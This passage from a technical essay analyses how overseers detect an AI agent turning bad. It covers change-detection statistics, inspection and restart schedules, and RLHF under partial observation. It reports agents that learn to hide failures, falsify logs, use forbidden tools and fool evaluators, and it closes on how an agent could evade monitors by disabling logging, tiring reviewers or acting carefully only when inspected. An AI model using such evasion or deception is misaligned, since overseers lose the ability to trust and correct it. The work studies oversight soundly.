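|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | True outputs | 0.429 | 5 tasks |
| 20% | Flags | 0.145 | 16 tasks |
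| 5% | True outputs | 0.041 | 56 tasks |
| 5% | Flags | 0.009 | 256 tasks |

The monitor's errors make detection about three times slower for the worse agent and more than four times slower for the milder one. If good and bad behaviour are aliased, D is zero and the overseer never detects the change, no matter how long the record is.

A mild deterioration can also do more total damage than a severe one. During the added delay, the agent with 20% harmful outputs produces about three more harmful outputs than a good agent would (0.19 × 16). The agent with 5% produces about ten more (0.04 × 256) because it goes undetected for much longer.

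Individual runs vary a great deal. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a noisy measurement whose average shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot. Shiryaev's rule with a threshold of 80% took around 500 measurements to detect the shift. In Xie and colleagues' simulation of the same kind of shift, CUSUM took only 60. Halving the CUSUM threshold would have sped up detection but also caused a false alarm at measurement 112, long before the change at measurement 500.

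Shiryaev's exact result assumes that signals are independent once the state is known, that the overseer knows their probabilities before and after the change, and that the chance of turning bad is the same at every task. Real agents may violate each of these assumptions. For example, tasks often come in related batches, and an agent may make more errors as its context fills up. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) proves that Shiryaev's rule remains nearly optimal for some kinds of dependent signals when α is small, subject to conditions on the probabilities of the change time.

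Usually the overseer also doesn't know what bad behaviour will look like. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) presents a test that needs only a description of expected behaviour. The test works like a gambler who bets against that description in every round. If the description is right, the gambler's wealth isn't expected to grow, so a large increase is evidence of a deviation. Because the best bet size depends on the unknown size of the deviation, the test averages over many bet sizes.

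In their setting, players in a repeated game should have nothing to gain by changing their actions. If a player could in fact gain η per round on average, the expected time to detection is at most proportional to

[ ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2) ] ÷ η²,

where b is the wealth that triggers the alarm. Halving the deviation therefore slightly more than quadruples this limit. The test assumes that play in each round is an independent draw from a fixed strategy. It also detects any profitable deviation from the benchmark, which need not be harmful.

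### When to look

The overseer may not have the resources to check every task. Between checks, its belief that the agent has turned bad rises predictably. With ρ = 0.1%, it goes from zero to 2% in about 20 tasks. The overseer can therefore decide in advance when to check next.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) adds a limit on the average number of observations before the change. Under its policy, the overseer skips observations while the belief is below a lower threshold, takes them while it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and stops the process when it is above the upper one. As the permitted probability of a false alarm falls, the policy's performance approaches that of Shiryaev's rule, which uses every observation. In simulations, the policy achieved delays comparable to those of random skipping with far fewer observations.

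The background mentioned Krishnamurthy's policy of shortening the interval between looks as the belief rises. For an agent that turns bad with a constant probability per task, two conditions are enough to make such a policy the best one:

- Each look costs the same. More complicated costs are possible, but they must satisfy ordering conditions.
- The signals have a consistent order, so that a "worse" signal always makes the bad state more likely. A monitor that either flags or does not flag meets this condition if it flags bad agents' work more often than good agents'.

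The threshold structure then holds for any penalties for delay and false alarms. Whether it appears also depends on how one describes the choices. If the overseer decides at every step only whether to look, the best policy may switch between skipping and looking several times as the belief rises. Krishnamurthy shows that this can be the threshold policy in another form, since "look three steps from now" becomes "skip, skip, look".

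With more than two hidden states, such as several ways of being bad, the overseer needs more than one number to describe its belief. The beliefs at which stopping is best still form a convex region, but Krishnamurthy described general conditions for an orderly inspection schedule as an open problem. The paper instead gives bounds that are easy to compute. It also proves that a policy's total expected loss changes only a little if the true probabilities differ slightly from the assumed ones. An overseer can therefore use the policy with a roughly correct kernel, but a serious error in the detection rate may make the policy perform poorly.

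The inspection rule for single outputs considers only the immediate expected loss, so it can fail badly when the hidden state persists. *Monitoring State Transitions in Markovian Systems with Sampling Cost* (Saurav, Shroff and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which a system moves once, with equal probability, to one of two states and stays there. Each wrong guess about the state adds a loss of 1 per step, and each inspection also adds a loss of 1. The rule never inspects, because guessing has an expected loss of only 0.5 per step, but that loss continues forever, whereas a single inspection after the move would end it. The best policy in the paper's model waits a fixed time after each inspection, depending on the state last seen. An overseer who suspects a lasting fault should therefore use a lower inspection threshold than the 2% belief calculated for isolated outputs.

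### When only a restart reveals the state

Sometimes the overseer learns nothing until it intervenes. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) studies a controller that can either leave a system alone and see nothing, or restart it and see its new state. The controller's belief then depends only on the state seen at the last restart and the time since then.

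If the expected loss in the next step is never lower than the loss now, the best policy is provably for the controller to restart once a time limit has passed. If the states can also be ordered from better to worse, and a worse state now makes worse states later more likely, the limit is shorter after a worse starting state. For the long-run average loss, the proof also requires that the expected loss settles at a steady level and that a restart prevents more loss than it causes.

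Suppose an agent session starts out good, has a 0.1% chance of turning bad on each task, and then adds $19 of expected loss per task. If a restart costs $10 and always produces a good session, the average loss per task is lowest when the overseer restarts every 33 tasks. Quadrupling the cost of a restart roughly doubles the interval. This calculation assumes that a bad session stays bad until the restart, which would be false for an agent that tends to recover from its own confusion, since waiting might then improve matters. If the fault lies in the model's weights or in memory that survives the restart, the new session may be as bad as the old one.

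### Where to place a limited number of sensors

An overseer may also have to choose what to observe. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) gives the example of a robot that starts in a random cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If the robot always knows its position, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can do equally well with only two sensors if they are in the two cells above the goal, because it can go right until it detects a sensor and then go down. If the sensors are in the middle and right cells of the top row, it needs 2.75 steps on average.

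In a second example, the robot starts on a line to the left or right of its goal, and each move succeeds half the time. If it learns only which side it is on, it needs four steps on average, as few as with full information. If it learns only its distance from the goal, it needs about 4.7 steps, even if it remembers all its earlier moves and observations. The side is more useful to know because it separates states that call for different actions. Likewise, a monitor that can tell correct changes from subtly wrong ones doesn't help an overseer who would approve both.

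Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve every case of this placement problem. If the decision-maker has no memory and never randomises, the problem becomes solvable but NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows very quickly with the number of states. Simple cases can be solved by direct comparison. Suppose an overseer can afford the running example's monitor for only one of two kinds of work: changes to live systems, 3% of which are harmful, or changes to documentation, 0.3% of which are harmful. According to the earlier table, the monitor is worth about $2.22 per task on the live systems and nothing on the documentation.

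### Change detection on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. Dubey uses CUSUM to add up how surprising an agent's behaviour is compared with healthy runs, which requires no labelled examples of failure. After an alarm, the overseer still has to find out what went wrong. Dubey cites work in which methods for examining failed runs identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2%.

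*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens (short pieces of text) a language model writes between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. Among hallucinations that the detectors caught, a more flexible classifier shortened this delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating its scores with CUSUM cut another 4.5. Most of the reduction therefore came from the better signal. The paper also reports an average that counts each miss as the longest possible delay, because a detector that caught only the easy cases could otherwise look fast.

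Results for groups of learning agents were weaker. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents' reward function changed during training, and one detector detected the change in only one of three runs, long after it happened. Another method tended to react sooner, but in one test it raised roughly 300 alarms before and after the change.

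In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) ran two monitors on recorded runs of a language-model agent doing simulated banking tasks. In the attacked runs, tool results contained hostile instructions, which sometimes led the agent to violate a security rule. Both monitors used 5% as the normal violation rate and were designed to stop at most 5% of normal runs. One compared the normal rate with a single alternative, 50%, and the other averaged over many alternatives.

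| Attacked runs | Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Runs with no alarm before the end | Violations per run without a monitor | Violations per run with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 runs of four tasks | Single alternative | 31 | 17 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 48 runs of four tasks | Many alternatives | 25 | 23 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 50 runs of eight tasks | Single alternative | 17 | 33 | 1.72 | 1.54 |
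| 50 runs of eight tasks | Many alternatives | 14 | 36 | 1.72 | 1.58 |

The monitors prevented few violations mainly because the runs were short. For the monitor with a single alternative, each violation adds ln(0.50 ÷ 0.05) = 2.30 to the evidence, each clean task subtracts ln(0.95 ÷ 0.50) = 0.64, and the alarm comes at ln 20 = 3.00. The alarm therefore requires at least two violations, and two within four tasks always trigger it. The agent violated a rule in half of the tasks in the four-task runs. If violations were independent, 11 in 16 runs (33 of 48) would contain at least two, close to the 31 alarms in the replay.

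In the eight-task runs, the attack was active in only some of the tasks, and about 21.5% of all tasks had a violation. This monitor's evidence stays level on average when the violation rate is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 2.30), or about 21.8%, so the evidence had almost no tendency to rise in these runs. The monitor that averages over many alternatives is meant to avoid this weakness, but it raised even fewer alarms in such short runs.

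The four-task runs also show the problem with averages that omit misses. Both monitors have an average delay of 3.1 tasks if a run without an alarm counts as a delay of four tasks. Averaging only the runs with an alarm makes the monitor with many alternatives look faster, at 2.36 tasks compared with 2.68 for the other.

Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 four-task runs without an attack, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm probability extends to 7.4%. The monitors also received the verified outcome of every task, which most overseers don't. An overseer who sees only an imperfect monitor's flags would usually need more tasks to gather the same evidence. Singh concludes that short deployments can't rely on statistical monitoring alone and also need runtime checks and limits on what the agent can access.

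## Training an agent on what the overseer perceives

The overseer's errors discussed so far lead to bad decisions about an agent whose behaviour stays the same. Developers also train agents on people's judgments, and errors in those judgments then affect what the agents learn to do. Lang and colleagues analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training language models. In the simple form they study, a person repeatedly compares two runs of an agent and chooses the better one. A program infers from these choices how much the person values each run, and the agent learns to produce runs with a high inferred value.

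### From choices to apparent return

A run is a sequence of states, and its return G is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. The person is noisily rational, like the simulated human in a supervision POMDP. If they see both runs in full, they prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [G(run 1) − G(run 2)])).

If β = 1 and a person values run 1 at 1 more than run 2, they choose run 1 in 73% of comparisons between the two. The program can infer the difference of 1 from that percentage. With enough comparisons, it recovers the return of every run up to an unknown constant, which doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every run doesn't change which policy is best.

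Lang and colleagues then change one assumption. The agent still sees every state, but the person sees only signals, such as a log, which a fixed observation kernel produces from the states. The person forms a belief B(run | log) about what happened, which need not be rational, and compares the average returns under that belief. The program still assumes that the person saw everything, so it credits each run with the value that the person assigned to its log. This is the run's apparent return:

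G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | log) × G(run′), where log is the log the actual run produces and the sum covers all runs the person considers possible.

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. If the state fully determines the signal the overseer receives, training with unlimited comparisons selects a policy with the highest J_obs, regardless of its J. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

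The agent in this model can choose actions that leave few traces, but it can't change the kernel, for example by editing the log afterwards. It can still learn to mislead the person.

### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is the software installation from the discussion of aliasing. The agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Once the driver is in place, the agent can do one of three things:

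- stop;
- install CUDA with normal logging, which records either a success or a failure;
- install CUDA with error messages suppressed, which records a success but leaves no trace of a failure.

The driver alone is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r. Let h be the probability that the person assigns to a hidden failure, as opposed to the agent having stopped, when the log mentions only the driver. This log then looks worth

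h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h × (5 + r).

A visible failure looks worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

h < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a person who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still teach the agent to conceal failures, because they give the agent some credit for possibly having stopped. If the person minds concealment much more, with r = 20, a suspicion of just over 20% is enough to prevent this.

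The table below gives the average returns with r = 1 in two situations. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time and the person thinks there is a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and the person thinks that chance is 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return (50% success, h = 50%) | Apparent return | True return (10% success, h = 90%) | Apparent return |
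|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The bold figures mark the best policy by each measure. In the first situation, training selects the policy that suppresses errors. That policy loses only 0.5 in true return, but the person overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents with different values of h and r, and the agents switched from suppressing errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts.

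The second situation shows that more suspicion does not always help. The agent should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But stopping looks like a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation with errors visible, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything. When the chance of success is below one third but not zero, no value of h leads training to the right policy, because suppressing errors always looks better than stopping. It produces the same log after a failure and a much better one after a success.

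### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short of it. Each error is zero otherwise. A policy's errors are the averages of these over its runs.

They then name two ways in which a policy can compare badly with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return:

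- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is higher and the apparent return is higher too.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is lower but the true return is lower too.

Suppressing errors in the first situation is deceptive inflation, because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The definition does not require intent. The futile installation in the second situation is overjustification. It reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, so the person is better informed, but it also lowers the true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

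The central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same signal. Let π* be a policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return, and let π_obs be a policy that has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any run, the apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because at least one of these errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

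J_obs(π) − J(π) = average overestimation error − average underestimation error.

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Higher overestimation together with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with lower J is overjustification.

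The theorem doesn't predict the size of the loss, and it doesn't cover training that stops well short of the highest apparent return. If some policy has both the highest apparent return and the highest true return, training may find it. The overseer can also misjudge a policy whether or not it is the best one. In one of the paper's examples, training favors a good option over an excellent one because the overseer can't tell the excellent one from a disastrous one. The agent's work is then better than it looks, but not the best available. In another example, the best policy looks better than it is.

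### Installing nothing, or logging too much

In a second example, both failures can arise from the same ambiguous log. The agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so the absence of a NumPy error can mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent didn't attempt it. A verbose setting also records successes, but the person would rather not read the longer log.

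Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a failure −1 and a verbose success 5 − r. Let p be the chance of success and d the probability that the person assigns to a quiet success when the log is silent. Stopping then looks worth 5d, and the verbose installation looks worth p × (5 − r) − (1 − p). Stopping looks better when

d > [p × (6 − r) − 1] ÷ 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 30%. The returns for a trusting person and a distrustful one are:

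| What the agent does after installing Python | True return | Apparent return if d = 90% | Apparent return if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | **4.5** | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | **2.0** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |

The trusting person teaches the agent to skip the installation and take credit for it. Compared with the quiet installation, skipping is deceptive inflation. It is also overjustification, because it removes a small underestimation error. The distrustful person teaches the agent to produce verbose logs that nobody wants. No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because skipping guarantees a silent log, whereas a real attempt may produce a visible error. In the simulations, the agents followed the predicted threshold except in four cases, where they used verbose logging although skipping should have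 looked better.

Lang and colleagues show that sometimes the person cannot avoid these results by changing how they give feedback. In a software version of their example, an agent can report that it did nothing, fake a repair or attempt a real one. A fake repair always looks like a success. A real attempt usually succeeds and looks the same as the fake, but occasionally it fails visibly. If the person rates apparent successes above visible failures, the agent does best by faking. If they rate apparent successes lower, the agent does best by doing nothing. No ratings make the real attempt the single best choice.

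### Why the gap closes for someone who knows the policy

Apparent and true return are equal for an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and how its environment works, and who updates their beliefs perfectly. For example, suppose the CUDA installation has a 50% chance of success and r = 1. If the evaluator knows that the agent always suppresses errors, silence can only mean a hidden failure, so h is 1. The silent log then looks worth −5, and the policy looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, its true return. If the evaluator knows that the agent always stops, h is 0 and stopping looks worth 1, which is also its true return. Normal logging has the highest return, at 3.5.

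This works for any policy and any fixed kernel, including a random one, because correct beliefs match the true frequencies on average. The evaluator may still misjudge a particular run. Even without a log, they could calculate the policy's average return from what they know of the policy and the environment.

Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic. The evaluator's beliefs would have to change every time training changed the policy, because silence from an agent that stops means something different from silence from an agent that hides its failures. In ordinary RLHF, the beliefs don't change with the policy, so an evaluator whose beliefs were well calibrated for an earlier version of the agent may reward a later version for hiding its failures.

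### Interpreting feedback through the person's beliefs

A less demanding remedy is to leave the person's beliefs unchanged and interpret the feedback in light of them. If the developer knows that the person took a silent log to mean a quiet success, the program can credit the person's approval to quiet successes rather than to what the agent did. Suppose the developer knows the entire belief matrix B, which has a row for each log and a column for each run. The person's choices reveal the believed return of every log, up to a constant, and the program then has to solve for the true returns.

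Sometimes more than one set of values fits the feedback. Suppose outcomes a and b produce the same log, outcome c produces a different one, and a person who sees the log shared by a and b thinks they are equally likely. The true values are 0 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. The feedback shows only that a and b average 0 and that c is worth 1. Values of 2, −2 and 1 would produce the same feedback, as would −100, 100 and 1, so more feedback of this kind cannot show which values are correct.

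If the program selects the values 2, −2 and 1, the agent learns to produce outcome a, whose true value is 0. Standard RLHF would have trained it to produce c, the best outcome. A correct model of the person's beliefs can therefore make the result worse if the program resolves the remaining uncertainty badly.

The changes to the returns that leave the feedback the same make up the kernel of B, written ker B. This is the term from linear algebra for everything that a matrix turns into zero, and it is unrelated to the observation kernel. Not every change is possible, however, because a run's return has to be the sum of the rewards for its states. Let Γ be the matrix that adds up these rewards, so that its image, im Γ, contains all the returns that some reward function can produce. What remains unknown is the intersection of the two:

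ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ.

The feedback determines the true returns up to a constant exactly when this intersection contains only zero.

The requirement that returns be sums of rewards can resolve an ambiguity that looks hopeless. Suppose an agent sometimes goes silent, and during silence it is either working or stuck. The signals for the two states are identical. But the person knows the agent's policy, from which it follows that a silence of one step means "stuck" 80% of the time, while a silence of two steps contains equal amounts of each on average. Ordinary steps are worth 0 and there is no discounting. If the feedback shows that the short silence is worth −1 and the long one 1, then

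0.2 × working + 0.8 × stuck = −1,
working + stuck = 1.

The only solution is 3 for working and −2 for stuck. If the short silence had also been evenly split, its equation would have been half of the other one, and the two equations could not have determined each value separately. Lang and colleagues use a similar example to show that differences in delay can reveal the value of states that always look the same.

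The NumPy example has no ambiguity either, but the CUDA example does. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. If the person considers the two cases equally likely, their feedback is consistent with a value of 10 for each, but also with 20 for a success with suppressed errors and 0 for a success with normal logging. Under the second set of values, the agent should suppress errors.

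Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method with a simulated person whose beliefs and choice probabilities the program knew exactly. Each case below had ten training runs, all of which gave the same result:

| Task | Chance of success | Person's belief about a silent log | Policy after standard training | Policy after corrected training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal logging |
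| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. But the theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy cases. The ambiguity remains in the second CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

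### When the belief model is not exact

A developer will never know a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. Let ρ be the size of the error in the assumed belief matrix. If ρ is small enough, then

error in the inferred returns ≤ ρ × size of the true returns × Q,

where Q depends on the true belief matrix. Q can be very large if the matrix is close to being ambiguous, so a small mistake in the beliefs can still produce a large one in the returns.

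If two equally likely outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the person recognises each correctly two thirds of the time, the expected value is 0 when they perceive the worse outcome and 1 when they perceive the better one. A true difference of 3 therefore shrinks to a believed difference of 1. To recover the true difference, the program has to divide by 2 × 2/3 − 1, or one third. If the developer wrongly assumes an accuracy of 70%, the program divides by 0.4 and gets 2.5, which is still fairly close. But if the real accuracy is 51% and the developer assumes 52%, the program gets 1.5, half the true difference, because the correct divisor is so close to zero that the small error doubles it. Correcting a monitor's flag rate is unstable for the same reason when the monitor barely distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones.

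It is also unrealistic to describe a person's beliefs as probabilities for every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces the sequences with features, the properties of a run that the person cares about. The true return is the sum of the features present, each weighted by its value to the person. The feedback is the same sum over the features the person believes to be present. The model therefore also applies when someone sees everything but misunderstands it.

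In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer rates four blocks of code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. One block has a vulnerability, but the reviewer sees none in any of the four. The ratings therefore contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings just as well as the correct one.

A fifth block with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice resolves this. If valid code is worth 5 and a vulnerability −10, for example, the reviewer gives 5 to the block with the missed vulnerability and −5 to the otherwise identical block where they notice it. The program can infer the vulnerability's value of −10 from the difference between the two ratings. If it can also detect the missed vulnerability, it can correct the first rating from 5 to −5, even though the reviewer never discovers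 the mistake.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true returns. This holds whenever the features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the person perceived in the examples they rated. In practice, the person must notice every relevant kind of flaw at least some of the time. If they never notice a certain kind, the agent can't learn to avoid it from their feedback, however well the developer understands their beliefs.

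The developer may not know which features the person uses, so Lang and Forré require only a model that covers the true one. A model covers the true model if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the true model allows. They prove that if the covering model is also complete, any reward function within it that fits the feedback gives the correct returns.

A more general model covers more possibilities but may leave more ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, a robot hand must press a button on a grid of four squares. The person sees the grid only from one side and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A model that treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button separately still recovers the correct returns if it allows only reward functions that assign equal value to mirrored and rotated scenes. Without that restriction, the general model still covers the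 true model, but the feedback no longer rules out a reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image.

To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a capable language model as the features. They would first fit a weighted sum of this activity to predict the person's feedback, giving the language model only what the person saw. They would then apply the same weights with the full record as input. Standard RLHF instead gives the reward model the full record from the start, so the reward model learns to associate the person's approval with actions the person did not see.

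If the person also understands less than the model, the developer would have to imitate that limited understanding, for instance by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments. Their theory also requires an exact covering, which no real language model is likely to achieve.

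### Experiments with misled evaluators

Researchers observed the problem before anyone formalised it. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. In a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file that a simulated evaluator couldn't see, so that a checklist appeared complete. Lang and Forré also cite Williams and colleagues (2024) as evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when people can't evaluate an AI properly.

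The best-known experiment on language models is less reliable than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a text and to programming problems. When answers are simply right or wrong, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. If people accept more answers while accuracy stays the same, false acceptances must rise or false rejections must fall. They reported that RLHF did not improve accuracy, but false acceptances rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

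Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found major bugs in the code, which they argue made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They also explain that the time-limited people did not provide the training rewards. An automatic check of the two easiest tests for each problem provided the reward for programs, and language models provided the rewards for answers. The original result is therefore weak evidence about training on the judgments of hurried people, although the mathematical argument does not depend on it.

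*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that a model can satisfy users more while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading but technically true statements, none of which the ratings alone would have revealed.

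People sometimes rate an answer wrongly because they can't foresee its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from the problem Lang and colleagues study, where the person is uncertain about what has already happened. It proposes simulating what happens after the conversation and collecting feedback in hindsight. In POMDP terms, this gives the evaluator a later and more informative signal, but only if the simulation is realistic.

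Automated evaluators can be misled too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve reasoning problems while an evaluator model answered questions about its solutions, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy improved at first. But when training continued long after that, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, so an overseer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that made the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions.

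Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the problems, or even only 1%, prevented the collapse. Lang and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, combining many low-effort evaluations based on partial information with a few high-effort ones based on full information. The result is encouraging for tasks with verifiable answers, but it is unclear whether such a small share would be enough for long agent tasks, where a bad action may be rare and may look different each time.

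The closest test of the theory on agents is *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), in which raters didn't see an agent's whole history. The agents did role-playing, online shopping and question-answering tasks. Some were deceptive even before additional training for task success, which raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks. In the question-answering task, some agents also used forbidden tools without disclosing it. The paper explains the result as Lang and colleagues would: training rewards an action that raters can't see if it makes success much more likely. One should therefore expect a rate near 100% in tasks where such actions are available and useful, and can't infer from it how common they are in ordinary work.

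The paper's own training method, which models evaluation as a game with partial observation, reduced deception to nearly zero. At least in the tasks tested, agents didn't have to deceive to succeed. Those trained with this method completed more tasks without forbidden tools than those trained with the strongest alternative, by an average of 15.3% in question answering and 39.8% in shopping.

Training can also make an agent's honesty depend more on what it believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning process. The researchers led some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewarded completing the task while the organisation's leaders demanded honesty, and led other copies to believe the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the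 time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify a log. A low rate of deception in front of a grader known to value honesty may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it expects a different grader.

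## When the agent influences what the overseer perceives

Agents in Lang and colleagues' model can learn to leave misleading logs, but the rule that turns a run into a log is fixed. In practice, an agent writes many of the records its overseer reads and may have access to the tools that produce the rest. It may also anticipate what the overseer will do. A POMDP can represent only some of this.

### Four kinds of influence

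The coding agent from the running example can influence what its overseer perceives in four ways:

- It can produce outputs that look good under a fixed kernel. The entries O(o | y) stay the same, but the agent produces more of the outputs that the monitor lets pass. Deceptive inflation works this way.
- It can choose actions that change the kernel for the output at hand. A harmful line is easier to find in a change of ten lines than in one of a thousand, so the detection rate depends on how the agent presents its work. Even a well-meaning assistant can have a reason to make a signal less informative.
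- It can change the overseer's sensors or condition lastingly. If the agent switches off a logging service, or submits so much work that the reviewer tires, the detection rate falls for later outputs too.
- It can adapt to the overseer's own rule, for instance by working more carefully on the kinds of change it expects the overseer to inspect.

An agent can have these effects without intending to mislead. A change may be long because the task was large, and a fast agent can exhaust a reviewer just by doing its job.

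When the agent produces outputs that look good, it changes only how often each true output occurs, which any POMDP can represent. How a change is presented and the condition of a logging service can be added to the hidden state, as the reviewer's tiredness was earlier. The overseer then needs to know how likely the agent is to produce good-looking outputs, alter the presentation or affect the logging service. But if the agent adapts to the overseer's rule, those probabilities depend on the policy the overseer is trying to choose.

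### Folding a known policy into the kernel

Suppose the overseer knows how each type of agent behaves. An agent of a given type produces output y with probability P(y | type), and the overseer perceives that output as o with probability O(o | y, type). Then

P(o | type) = Σ P(y | type) × O(o | y, type), where the sum runs over all true outputs y.

The result is an ordinary observation kernel with one row for each agent type, and the overseer can update beliefs with it as before. The earlier calculation for an agent that turns bad already used such a kernel. The flag rate was 5.85% for the good agent and 22% for the bad one, whose outputs were harmful 20% of the time.

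That calculation used the same detection rate for both types. Now suppose the bad agent's harmful changes are also harder to recognise, and the monitor detects only 10% of them. It flags 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 6% of the bad agent's outputs. Each flag multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by about 1.03 instead of 3.8. Making false stops ten times rarer adds more than 100,000 tasks to the delay, compared with 16 before. At a detection rate of 9.25%, the two types would be exactly aliased.

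The POMDP is still correct here. An overseer who knows these figures isn't deceived, and can see that the flags are almost worthless and that they need a different signal.

The overseer can also model an agent whose policy reacts to events. If the overseer knows that the agent works carefully for ten tasks after every inspection, the state must include the number of tasks since the last inspection. The usual methods then give the best times to inspect.

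An overseer that doesn't know the agent's policy can treat it as part of the hidden type and assign probabilities to the possible policies. But there are far too many policies to list, and some produce the same signals.

The model fails more fundamentally if the agent reacts to the overseer's policy. Suppose there is no monitor, and the overseer can either approve a change or pay $2 for a reliable inspection, which is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 2%. The agent's outputs are harmful 1% of the time when it expects inspections and 5% of the time when it doesn't. An overseer who has inspected everything has found a harm rate of 1%, so the POMDP's optimal policy is to stop inspecting. Harm then rises to 5%, and the loss to $5 per task. Once the overseer updates the estimate, the optimal policy is to inspect everything, and harm falls back to 1%.

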